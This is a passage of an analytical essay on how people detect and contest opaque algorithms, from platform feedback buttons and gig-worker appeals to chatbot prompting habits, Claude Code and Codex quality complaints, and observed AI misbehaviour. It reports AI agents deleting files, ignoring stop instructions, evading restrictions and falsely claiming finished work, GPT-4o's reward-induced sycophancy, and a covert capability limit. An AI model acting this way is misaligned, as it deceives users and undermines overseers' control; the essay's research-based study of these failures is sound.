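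Whether the buttons work also depends on what they are meant to do. YouTube replied, in a statement quoted by 9to5Google, that they "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because this could create echo chambers. "Don't recommend channel" did fairly well at blocking channels, cutting recommendations from the rejected channel from about 0.4% of the total to 0.1%. But a viewer who rejects a horror compilation because horror upsets her hasn't got what she wanted if YouTube recommends one from another channel. YouTube could prevent some of this disappointment by saying next to the button that it blocks the channel and not the topic.

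Meta tells users who choose "See less" for an ad topic that they "won't get as many ads about that topic". Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, tested the setting on ads about parenting and weight control, which can distress people who have lost a pregnancy or had an eating disorder. They collected 3,868 ads from 201 Facebook users over three rounds and asked a random half of them to choose "See less" for one of the topics.

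| Share of ads related to the topic | Before | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, chose "See less" | 16% | 14% |
| Parenting, comparison group | 13% | 19% |
| Weight control, chose "See less" | 4% | 11% |
| Weight control, comparison group | 3% | 16% |

Neither topic showed a statistically significant benefit. Castleman and Korolova call the setting ineffective, which is a stronger conclusion than their figures support. On both topics, people who chose "See less" did better than the comparison group, and with no more than 22 ads from each person, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The test was also demanding, because the researchers had asked 141 participants who saw no ads on their topic to visit relevant advertisers' websites. Meta was therefore receiving signs of interest from people who had asked to see less. That is realistic, though, because someone who is tired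 of diet ads may still look up a gym.

The explanations attached to the ads were even less helpful. Among ads for local businesses and services, 67% came with only generic reasons, such as that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States. Even if accurate, such a reason doesn't explain why a woman keeps seeing ads for a weight-loss clinic in her own town. Castleman and Korolova suspect that Meta built both tools for a time when advertisers picked their audiences by interest. As advertisers let Meta's software choose audiences instead, users may be blocking interests the software no longer needs. The researchers couldn't see which ads used automated targeting, so this is a guess, but it fits what practitioners say about how Meta now sells ads.

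A real control that barely works can persuade people that they have no influence at all, which is the opposite of the risk with a fake control. A viewer who stops clicking "Dislike" on YouTube loses little at the moment. But if YouTube made the button five times as effective next year, she wouldn't find out, because she no longer clicks it. Her resignation, accurate at first, would then be very close to learned helplessness.

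A more convenient control can keep people trying for longer. In Mozilla's test, volunteers who could see the one-click button sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos, compared with 37 from volunteers who had only YouTube's own menus. The difference became statistically significant only after Mozilla excluded everyone who had sent more than 50 pieces. But if the button still does little, it just gives people more chances to be disappointed. YouTube could also tell each viewer how many videos it has withheld because of her clicks, so she could see their effect without counting tens of thousands of recommendations. An outside auditor would need to check the number, because an invented one would satisfy viewers just as well as an empty explanation does.

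### What appeals can and can't reveal

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment on different ways to appeal a social media platform's moderation decision. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made people think the system was fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made them feel more in control. In their appeals, people challenged the decision itself, but they also questioned whether the platform should be moderating such content at all and whether software should be doing it, and a form for reviewing one post can't settle those questions.

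This is discouraging for a company that wants an appeals form to calm its users, but an appeal that restores a courier's account is valuable even if she is still just as angry afterwards. To find out whether appeals do this, researchers would need records of their outcomes rather than questionnaires.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they remove or demote a post, and requires all but the smaller ones to handle complaints for free. By the European Commission's count, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions in the law's first two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, whose decisions aren't binding. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.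 Not every reversal means that someone found a mistake, because one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, decides in the user's favor by default if the platform doesn't send it the disputed content.

Comparable records for gig workers are scarce. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas for a report published in 2025. Forty had lost access to an account, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Surveys like this tend to miss people who lost their only account and left gig work, so the true share cleared may be lower.

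The reversal rate depends on who chooses to appeal, so a rate of 52% doesn't prove that half of all decisions are wrong. Suppose two platforms each penalize 1,000 users. On both, 38 users appeal, and reviewers who never make mistakes reverse 20 of the penalties. The reversal rates are the same, but one platform could have wrongly penalized many more of the users who didn't appeal.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
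|---|---|---|
| Wrong penalties | 100 | 500 |
| Appeals by wrongly penalized users | 20 | 20 |
| Appeals by correctly penalized users | 18 | 18 |
| Reversal rate | 53% | 53% |
| Wrong penalties among users who didn't appeal | 80 of 962 (8%) | 480 of 962 (50%) |

Two platforms could publish identical statistics even if their users had different reasons for not appealing. On platform A, a fifth of wrongly penalized users appeal, and most of the penalized users who don't appeal know they broke the rules. On platform B, only one in 25 wrongly penalized users appeals, and the rest may be helpless, resigned, too busy or unaware that they can appeal.

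A fall in the number of appeals is ambiguous, since the software may have improved or people may have given up. A platform or regulator could investigate by reviewing a random sample of penalties that nobody appealed. If half turned out to be wrong, the next step would be to ask those users why they didn't appeal.

Even this sample would leave out decisions that people can't recognize as decisions. For example, a courier doesn't get a notice each time an order goes to someone else. Some platforms also have no appeals to count. On the one Rahman studied, freelancers couldn't appeal their ratings.

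### The right to an explanation

Some drivers have gone to court to find out why a platform penalized them. Drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain, sued in Amsterdam because both companies handled drivers' data through Dutch subsidiaries. European data protection law restricts when software alone can make decisions that seriously affect people, and it entitles those people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

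A lower court rejected much of the drivers' case in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with them. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its employees had reviewed the evidence. The court considered the employees' role little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain the decisions. It also ordered Ola to explain how it used data such as fraud scores and earnings profiles. The court held that trade secrets didn't justify withholding everything. That October, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply in two drivers' cases.

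The ruling matters because a driver can answer a specific accusation. If Uber tells him it closed his account because two phones were using it, he can produce the receipt for the new phone he bought that day. But the drivers waited more than two years for the ruling, even with help from a union and from Worker Info Exchange, the nonprofit that later obtained the British pay records. Few people who have just lost their income can pursue a case for that long on their own.

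The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, should make this faster for gig workers. Its main rules on automated decisions are these:

- A human being, not software, must decide to suspend or close an account.
- The platform must give written reasons for this no later than the day it takes effect.
- Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that software made or supported, and must have a contact person to discuss it with.
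- If a worker asks for a review, the platform must reply with specific reasons within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her.

The directive also covers decisions that software only "supported", which avoids most of the argument about whether Uber's employees had really decided anything. Companies may still be tempted to have an employee approve whatever the software suggests. An inspector could check for this by measuring how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software, or by slipping in some cases with obvious errors.

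Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write these rules into national law. Governments often miss such deadlines, and a directive generally gives people no rights against a private company until their country passes a law to implement it. A courier's right to an explanation may therefore depend for some time on which country she works in. It is also too early to know how often the new reviews will reverse a decision.

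### Knowing the rule and changing it

An explanation is less useful to someone who can't act on it. In *Platform workers need more than algorithmic transparency*, Octavia (2026) argues that regulators should focus less on transparent pricing and more on the power that algorithms give platforms. She describes an Indonesian platform that now sells subscriptions to drivers and gives subscribers priority, so drivers who don't pay get fewer or less efficient orders. The platform advertises this rule, but drivers who understand it must still either pay or lose work.

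Jakarta's motorcycle taxi drivers have built networks to support one another without being given an explanation of the algorithms that govern them. For *Algorithmized Not Atomized*, Qadri (2023) visited 30 communities of drivers for Gojek and its competitor Grab in 2019 and 2020. The drivers meet at basecamps, which range from a blanket and a banner by the road to a shelter with a television, and keep in touch through hundreds of WhatsApp groups. Many communities have elected officers and pooled insurance. Members escort ambulances carrying a driver's relatives through traffic, and an emergency team responds to accidents and robberies. Qadri calls this *distributed solidarity* because it is rooted in particular places but extends across the city.

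The apps unintentionally helped it grow. Traditional motorcycle taxi drivers could pick up passengers only at their own station, so every newcomer was a rival. Drivers who use an app still compete for orders, but they can get them anywhere, so friends in other neighborhoods are useful.

These communities also pass on advice about the software. At one basecamp, Qadri met a senior driver advising others on how to recover a closed account, and at another, a driver explaining how to recognize fake orders. Such advice may or may not work. Kejo, a driver interviewed for Pulitzer Center's *The Gig Workers Fighting Back Against the Algorithms* (2022), performed therapy on his own account by refusing food orders until the app sent him passengers, whereas therapists in Yogyakarta accepted as many orders as they could. A basecamp could compare the two methods because it has enough drivers to try both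 at once.

Community gave the drivers bargaining power. "You don't have worker power without worker community", the law professor Veena Dubal told the Pulitzer Center's reporters. Gojek now sends representatives to basecamps to discuss planned changes. After a campaign by Kejo's group, it also began charging customers for parking at some malls and offices, which drivers had often paid for themselves. Another drivers' association threatened to strike before Jakarta hosted the Asian Games in 2018. The transport ministry met with the drivers and eventually recognized motorcycle taxis, which previously had no legal status.

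Gojek has pushed back by cracking down on unauthorized apps and winning over some community leaders with side jobs and early access to new features. Qadri's account may also make solidarity look more common than it is, because she interviewed drivers at their basecamps, where a driver without friends is unlikely to be. And when drivers rely on each other, the company may not hear about its own faults. One driver told Qadri that when they have problems, "we run to our friends and basecamp, not to Grab". If Grab's software is suspending people by mistake, a friend who knows how to recover one driver's account doesn't stop the software from suspending others.

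The drivers' victories support Octavia's point that power matters more than transparency, but they concerned things everyone could see, such as whether a driver had paid for parking. Drivers don't know how the software distributes orders, so they can't tell whether to demand a different rule or accept that there are too many drivers. The British drivers' records replaced a suspicion about Uber's share of fares with a figure they could use in negotiations or in court.

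The Platform Work Directive gives workers some means of acting together. Platforms must provide a way for workers to contact one another privately. Workers' representatives can bring in an expert to examine the algorithms, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for the expert. Drivers in Jakarta have already built their own network for contacting one another, but they would still need Gojek's records to find out who gets the orders and why.

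## Chatbot users: tests of prompting habits and of complaints that a model got worse

Chatbots are opaque algorithms too, because their developers can't fully explain why one wording produces a better answer than another, and companies keep changing them. But users and researchers can test a prompting habit far more easily than a courier, who can't replay a slow day to find out whether restarting the app would have brought an order. They can ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly, with and without a favorite phrase, and compare the answers.

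### Tips, threats and courtesy

Some people offer chatbots money, a habit that spread after an informal test on X in December 2023, which Search Engine Journal describes. ChatGPT's answers were 11% longer when the prompt offered a $200 tip, 6% longer for $20, and 2% shorter when the user ruled out a tip. The test measured only length, and longer answers aren't necessarily better. Other people threaten chatbots. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them".

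Researchers at the Wharton School tested such habits in a series called Prompting Science. They mainly used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with a PhD in the relevant field score about 65%. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) also used 100 engineering questions and tested eight additions to the prompt, including offers of a $1,000 or trillion-dollar tip and threats to punch the model or kick a puppy. A later study, which Knowledge at Wharton summarizes, told models to answer as an expert, a layperson or a child.

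| Habit | Models | Attempts per question | Average effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please" or "I order you" | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | Almost none |
| Tips, threats and pleas | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | Mostly none, with a few exceptions |
| Expert personas | Six models | 25 | No consistent gain |

There are too many exceptions to be pure luck. The researchers tested eight additions on five models with two sets of questions, which makes 80 comparisons. Chance alone would make about four of these statistically significant, and they found 15. But the effects didn't carry over from one model to another. A story about a mother with cancer and a billion-dollar reward raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by almost ten points, and no other addition raised any model's score as much. An email threatening to shut the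 model down lowered the scores of both Gemini models, because they sometimes responded to the email instead of answering the question.

Users believe in expert personas partly because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all encouraged them to assign roles. A persona does change the tone of an answer, which may be what the user wants. But some models given the wrong specialty declined to answer for lack of expertise, in some cases on more than 10 of 25 attempts.

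### Large effects that cancel out

On some individual questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was up to 60 percentage points higher with "please" than with "I order you", and on others it was up to 60 points lower. These differences canceled out across the whole set of questions. Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which questions a phrase would help.

They also report swings of up to 36 points from tips and threats, but these are less impressive because chance could produce them. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 25 answers to the same prompt will differ by at least 36 points about once in 65 tries, and the study made thousands of comparisons. With 100 attempts, as in the politeness test, chance would almost never produce a gap of 60 points.

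A user who doesn't know that a chatbot's answers to the same question vary by chance can easily acquire a ritual. Suppose a chatbot gets a certain hard question right half the time. A user gets a wrong answer, adds "I'll tip you $1,000" and asks again. Even if the tip does nothing, the new answer will be right half the time, and she then has no reason to ask again without it. Chatbots also handle most everyday requests well, so whatever she habitually types will usually precede a good answer. In laboratory experiments, frequent success encouraged superstition.

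Even a careful test can mislead a chatbot user. If she asks one question 100 times with "please" and 100 times with "I order you", she may find a 60-point difference in accuracy. That result would hold for that question, but it wouldn't show that courtesy helps in general. To test the habit, she needs many different questions whose answers she already knows, and few people have such a collection.

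Advice about prompting can reverse because of one study. UNU's *The Politeness Paradox* used a Penn State study of tone to claim that being rude to AI "unlocks shockingly better results". A reader who tries rudeness on a few questions has a fair chance of seeing the claim confirmed.

The Wharton researchers tested models, not people, so they can't say how many users believe in these phrases. Someone who types "please" out of good manners isn't superstitious. Companies have also replaced all the named models with newer ones, which may react differently. Lennart Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that people once assumed personas would really help, "but it matters less today". Some of these habits may have worked when people learned them.

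### Instruction files for coding agents

Newer habits involve coding agents, which use an AI model to read, write and run code with little supervision. Many developers give the agent an instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that describes the project and how to work on it. More than 60,000 public projects have one, and the companies that make agents recommend using one.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written a file like AGENTS.md, and 300 tasks from projects without one. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be luck. Files the agents wrote themselves lowered it by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other, which could also be luck, but these files reliably raised the cost by at least 20%.

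The agents did follow the files, and the extra testing and exploring accounted for the higher cost. An instruction file is more persuasive than a fake slider because a developer who writes "always run the tests" can watch the agent run them, and may take this as a sign that the code is getting better.

A second experiment, reported in Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), used newer models. Khatri ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17, three times under each condition. Claude Code solved 53% without the project's context file and 56% with it, while Codex solved 59% without it and 57% with it. The experiment was too small to settle whether the file helps, since it would have missed even a 30-point improvement 43% of the time. The failures are more informative, because in the near misses the agents had generally made engineering mistakes that no fact in the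 file would have prevented.

One file did seem to save time by including a warning that the project's full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished 23% sooner, though this was tested on only five tasks. An agent can't easily learn from the code alone that a test is slow, so writing it down is a sensible adaptation. Gloaguen and colleagues likewise advise developers to include only requirements the agent wouldn't find elsewhere, and to leave out the project overview that many of them write.

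One developer described a more elaborate method in a comment under a Hacker News post by Boris Cherny (bcherny), who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Whenever the agent's displayed reasoning contains the word "pragmatic", his software interrupts it with a message that a pragmatic fix is always wrong. The software also interrupts when the agent attributes a problem to a "pre-existing issue", because in his experience "it's never pre-existing". Another user replied that problems in his own projects sometimes were pre-existing. The developer could test whether the interruptions help by switching them off for a random half of his tasks.

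### The complaints about Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many Claude Code users said it had become worse. They complained that it ignored instructions, took bad shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Many suspected that Anthropic was weakening the model to save computing power. Demand had surged, the service had suffered outages, and on March 26 the company announced that subscribers would use up their allowances faster at busy times.

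The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. On April 2 she posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening or changing a file. According to *Has Your AI Model Gotten Stupider?*, the agent had gone from reading about 6.6 files per edit to about 2. Laurenzo also estimated that its reasoning had become much shorter since February, and concluded that nobody could trust it with complex engineering.

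Cherny disputed her conclusion. He said that a February update had only hidden the reasoning, which would make it look shorter in stored logs. He acknowledged that since February 9 the model had set the length of its own reasoning, and that Anthropic had lowered the default effort from high to medium in early March. The hidden reasoning is a good objection to the estimates of reasoning length, but it doesn't explain the drop in file reading, because the logs would still record each time the agent opened a file.

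Other evidence was weaker. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* recounts an April 7 post on X claiming that someone had measured Claude becoming 67% "dumber". That figure matches Laurenzo's estimate of how much the reasoning had shortened, which isn't a measure of intelligence. On April 12 a company called BridgeMind announced that the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 on its benchmark had fallen by 15 points. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

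### Three changes

On April 23 Anthropic published its own explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It named three changes.

| Change | In effect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, to shorten long waits | March 4 to April 7 | Users said the agent seemed less intelligent |
| A bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | The agent became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd choices of tools |
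| An instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls | April 16 to April 20 | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

The bug affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. Claude Code should have cleared the old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume, but it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn. The agent therefore carried on without a record of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic thinks this also explains why some people used up their allowances unusually fast.

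Users were right that Claude Code had got worse, and partly right about the cause. Anthropic had lowered the default effort on purpose, but had announced it in the list of updates and in an on-screen message. The bug was an accident, and Anthropic did not intend the limit on words to reduce quality, a effect that weeks of internal testing had failed to reveal. But BridgeMind's alarming result appeared two days after the bug was fixed and four days before the limit on words was introduced, when by Anthropic's account there was little left to detect.

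This is the company's account, and outsiders can't check it against the software's internal records. The three changes also don't account for the start of the decline, which Laurenzo dated to February, before any of them. The switch to letting the model decide how long to think could explain the earlier start, as Cherny had suggested, but the April 23 report doesn't mention that switch. VentureBeat also found that when Anthropic raised the default again on April 7, the public list of updates mentioned only API and business customers, so individual subscribers may have waited longer for the change.

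### Why the faults were hard to find

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. The three changes also affected different users at different times, so two developers might disagree about whether anything was wrong even if both described their own experience accurately.

Neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' daily use reproduced the problems at first. Many employees weren't using the public version of Claude Code, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug from the people looking for it. The faulty code had passed human and automated review and several kinds of testing. After engineers began looking for the bug, they needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

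Anthropic says the fixes were possible because users sent reports through the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. A report such as "It forgets its plan whenever I come back from lunch" would have led an engineer straight to the idle sessions, while "Claude feels dumber" gives an engineer nothing to look for. Starting a new session would have been the right response to the forgetfulness, because the bug lasted only until the end of the session.

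One person would have found it nearly impossible to detect the third change in the four days available. If the 3% drop means that an agent went from solving 70% of tasks to 67%, a user would need almost 3,800 tasks before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of noticing. Anyone who felt sure that week that Claude Code had got worse was probably reacting to what had happened earlier in the month, unless the instruction did more harm in real work than in the evaluation.

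Most users kept the medium setting even after Anthropic added a startup notice and a selector for changing it. Some probably preferred faster answers, and others never took in the message, so keeping the default wasn't necessarily passive. One person wrote under Cherny's post that he hadn't known about the new default until "the quality of output nosedived", and that he lost about a day of work. He then set the effort to maximum and said he hadn't had a terrible session since. He was probably right to credit the setting, because more reasoning generally improves results.

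Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, found Claude Code "extremely sloppy" in the first half of April, even with the effort set to maximum. The bug was active for part of that time, and no effort setting would have fixed it. Anthropic's staff were emphasizing the default effort setting at the time, but users who had already chosen the maximum had good reason to doubt that the default explained everything.

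Those early replies did lasting damage. Users said the company had gaslit them, either online or to Nolan (2026) for *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, and some canceled their subscriptions. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, complained that people "make you start questioning the quality of your own work". Cotter's account of black box gaslighting predicts this kind of self-doubt, which was hard to find among creators. Speculation about a shortage of computing power also continued after the report. Lower effort does save computing power, so users can't tell whether Anthropic cared more about saving it or about reducing waiting times.

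### Complaints that measurement didn't confirm

Users of Codex had made similar complaints the previous autumn, after OpenAI released a new model for it on September 15, 2025. OpenAI assigned a team to investigate the complaints full-time for a week. It moved all employees to the version that customers used, sorted through more than 100 reports a day, and compared versions of the software going back months. Tibo (2025) reported for the team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that it had found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

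The team did find smaller faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug could make the model switch languages mid-sentence. Codex also became less accurate each time it replaced a long conversation with a summary, which was happening in a growing share of sessions. A user whose projects had grown over the summer could therefore get worse results from unchanged software. Users also reported longer waits, but OpenAI's records showed that delays had generally shrunk. Part of the reason for these reports may be that the new model sometimes retried a task with longer and longer time limits.

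People may also complain because they have become used to a tool that once seemed magical and have begun to notice its flaws, an explanation that Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* mentions in connection with Claude. A developer can check for a real decline by saving a few dozen tasks while she is satisfied with the tool and running them again when she suspects it has got worse. A set that small will reveal only a large drop, but many of the complaints describe one.

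Company forums do little to distinguish these explanations. In the thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, some people reported that the program kept freezing, others that it had become almost useless for small tasks, and one was glad "I’m not the only one who is experiencing this". Their problems may have differed from each other's, or from that of the person who started the thread.

OpenAI's failure to find a large fault didn't prove that none existed. In January 2026 a user reported that a security change, first released on October 1, was causing a problem, and he supplied measurements and a way to reproduce it. His account, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, lists the fix that followed. The change can't explain complaints from September, before it was released, but OpenAI's team had missed the fault while looking for this kind of problem.

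### A hidden limit that users didn't notice

In April, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." On June 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately gave weaker help on some requests related to building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The safeguard makes it harder to dismiss suspicions of secret weakening as paranoia. But it was meant to avoid speeding up other developers' work on powerful AI, so it doesn't confirm the earlier suspicion that Anthropic weakened Claude to save computing power.

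Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that people learned of this limit from a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document, and that researchers were protesting within hours of the release. Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible. If the company had left out the paragraph, an affected researcher would have seen only a mediocre answer to a difficult question, which models often give without any safeguard.

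The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic had made earlier safeguards more precise partly because users complained when one blocked a harmless request, but users can't complain about a block they don't see. Nearly all the safety researchers the essay's author spoke to couldn't tell whether the hidden limit covered their work, and they hesitated to use the model at all. The limit applied to 0.03% of traffic, but it was putting off people it might never have affected.

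After the change, one commenter on the essay asked Fable to check the mathematics in a research paper, and a notice said that an older model, Opus 4.8, had taken over. The work was good, and the commenter wrote, "I would not know without explicit notice".

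## What people notice and miss when an AI system acts against them

The commenter who got good work from an older model learned only from a notice that the model had been switched. Misaligned behavior rarely comes with a notice, so someone has to spot it. Users have caught some faults within days, but in experiments where researchers secretly built a bias into an AI system, many participants missed it.

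### Flattery and goblins

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, fueled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company monitored user feedback over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

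Users had also helped cause the problem. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers in several ways and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes probably weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited flattery. Before the release, a small number of users also tried the new version and seemed to like it.

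Flattery is hard to recognize when you are receiving it. If ChatGPT praises a shop owner's plan to borrow €50,000 for candle wax, she will probably click thumbs-up unless she already suspects the plan is bad. A stranger who sees her screenshot can spot the flattery more easily because he isn't hoping the plan will work.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy and its other tests looked good, so it went ahead with the release. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI didn't publish the number of complaints, so only a small minority of users may have noticed the fault, while most people missed or enjoyed it.

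The next habit was mentioning goblins and gremlins. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common.

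One user could hardly have measured the 175% rise in mentions of goblins. If one answer in 1,000 mentioned a goblin before the rise, someone who reads 300 answers a month would still expect fewer than one such answer a month after it. People noticed because the word is so strange, and OpenAI could then count it across everyone's conversations.

OpenAI found the cause after GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more often. ChatGPT let people choose its personality, and one called Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy answer had about 78 times as many mentions as any other answer. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to answers to the same problems that didn't.

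The habit then spread to conversations with people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI found many of the creatures in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, and thinks that training a model on its own answers reinforces such tics. It retired Nerdy in March 2026 and removed the reward, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added an instruction to suppress the references.

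A user who saw goblins in her answers couldn't have guessed that a personality she had never selected was responsible, but she could still make a useful report by sending OpenAI the strange answer and leaving the explanation to people with the training records. The TikTok users who blamed censorship for problems caused by a power outage instead gave the company a theory to dispute.

Both of OpenAI's faults were unusually easy to report. One screenshot could show the problem, many people saw the same thing, and OpenAI gained little by defending it. If a chatbot instead reviewed a favored company's rivals slightly more harshly, each review might look reasonable on its own.

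### The incidents that users post

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organization in London, looks for AI misbehavior in what users post on X. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, were interested in *scheming*, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and in related behavior that is only covert or only misaligned. They collected posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026, in four steps:

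1. They searched for posts that mentioned AI along with suspicious behavior or a shocked reaction, and that included an image or a link to a conversation. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. An inexpensive AI model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read these posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence for scheming out of 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
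4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

In these incidents, AI agents typically deleted data, ignored instructions to stop, got around restrictions or claimed to have done work they hadn't. Most of the harm was minor or reversible, though some people lost files for good.

About three quarters of the incidents scored 5. That score requires clear evidence of misaligned or covert behavior, but allows for partial evidence, minor misconduct or some doubt about the report's credibility. On 52 test posts, the model's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts had agreed with each other. This suggests the scoring was reasonable, but neither the model nor the experts could be sure that a screenshot was genuine or that the user had included everything important.

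Users sometimes supported their reports with confessions they got by confronting the agent, which admitted to deceiving them or having a hidden motive. Such confessions are much weaker evidence than a missing file. A sycophantic model may agree with an accusation just as GPT-4o agreed with a bad idea, and asking it for a motive may lead it to make one up.

The monthly count rose from 65 incidents to 319, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. More talk about scheming therefore can't explain the whole rise. But incidents would have tripled if people had used three times as many agents, each misbehaving as often as before. Users may also have learned to post better evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the rise could partly reflect greater use or attention.

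The Centre has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from Britain's AI Security Institute. It logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The Centre had already counted 319 in the month to March 12, so if it was still counting in the same way, the monthly number fell by about half by June and then recovered in July. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports a total of over 1,600 for 2026 by late August.

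Eastern Eye also notes that an incident enters the collection only if someone notices it, recognizes that it matters and reports it publicly. Most of this year's cases came from software developers using AI at work. Developers can inspect files and logs, and many have colleagues on X who want to hear about a misbehaving agent. A courier who suspects that software is withholding orders can't inspect its files or logs and has no such audience.

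The three conditions can greatly distort the count. Suppose agents delete files against instructions 10,000 times and give slanted advice 10,000 times. The table uses invented rates to show how many cases of each would reach the collection.

| | Deleted files | Slanted advice |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| User notices something wrong | 9,000 | 200 |
| User recognizes it as the AI's misbehavior | 4,500 | 50 |
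| User posts it with evidence | 90 | 1 |

The two kinds of misconduct are equally common, but the collection would contain 90 times as many deletions as cases of slanted advice. If slanted advice became ten times as common, the total number of cases would rise only from 91 to 100. The paper's results fit this pattern. The researchers found no clear case of a model whose displayed reasoning differed from its real reasoning, and they suggest that users may find such cases too subtle to notice.

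The companies can see far more than their users post. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had behaved unexpectedly. That is many times the Observatory's total for the year, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because a company's investigation can include tests and internal work that no customer saw.

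### Influence that people miss

A collection of posts can't show how much its contributors overlooked. But researchers who deliberately bias an AI for an experiment know the bias is there, and can ask participants whether they noticed it.

In two experiments, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and others asked 2,582 people to write about social issues such as the death penalty. For some of them, an AI writing assistant suggested ways to finish their sentences that favored one side. A survey afterwards showed that those people's opinions had moved toward the AI's side. More than half hadn't noticed that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. The AI's suggestions also changed opinions more than a list of similar arguments did.

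Telling participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, didn't stop their opinions from shifting. This is a problem for any plan that relies on alert users, because even someone who recognizes the bias may not be able to resist it. They could still report it, though, which can lead the developer to remove it for everyone.

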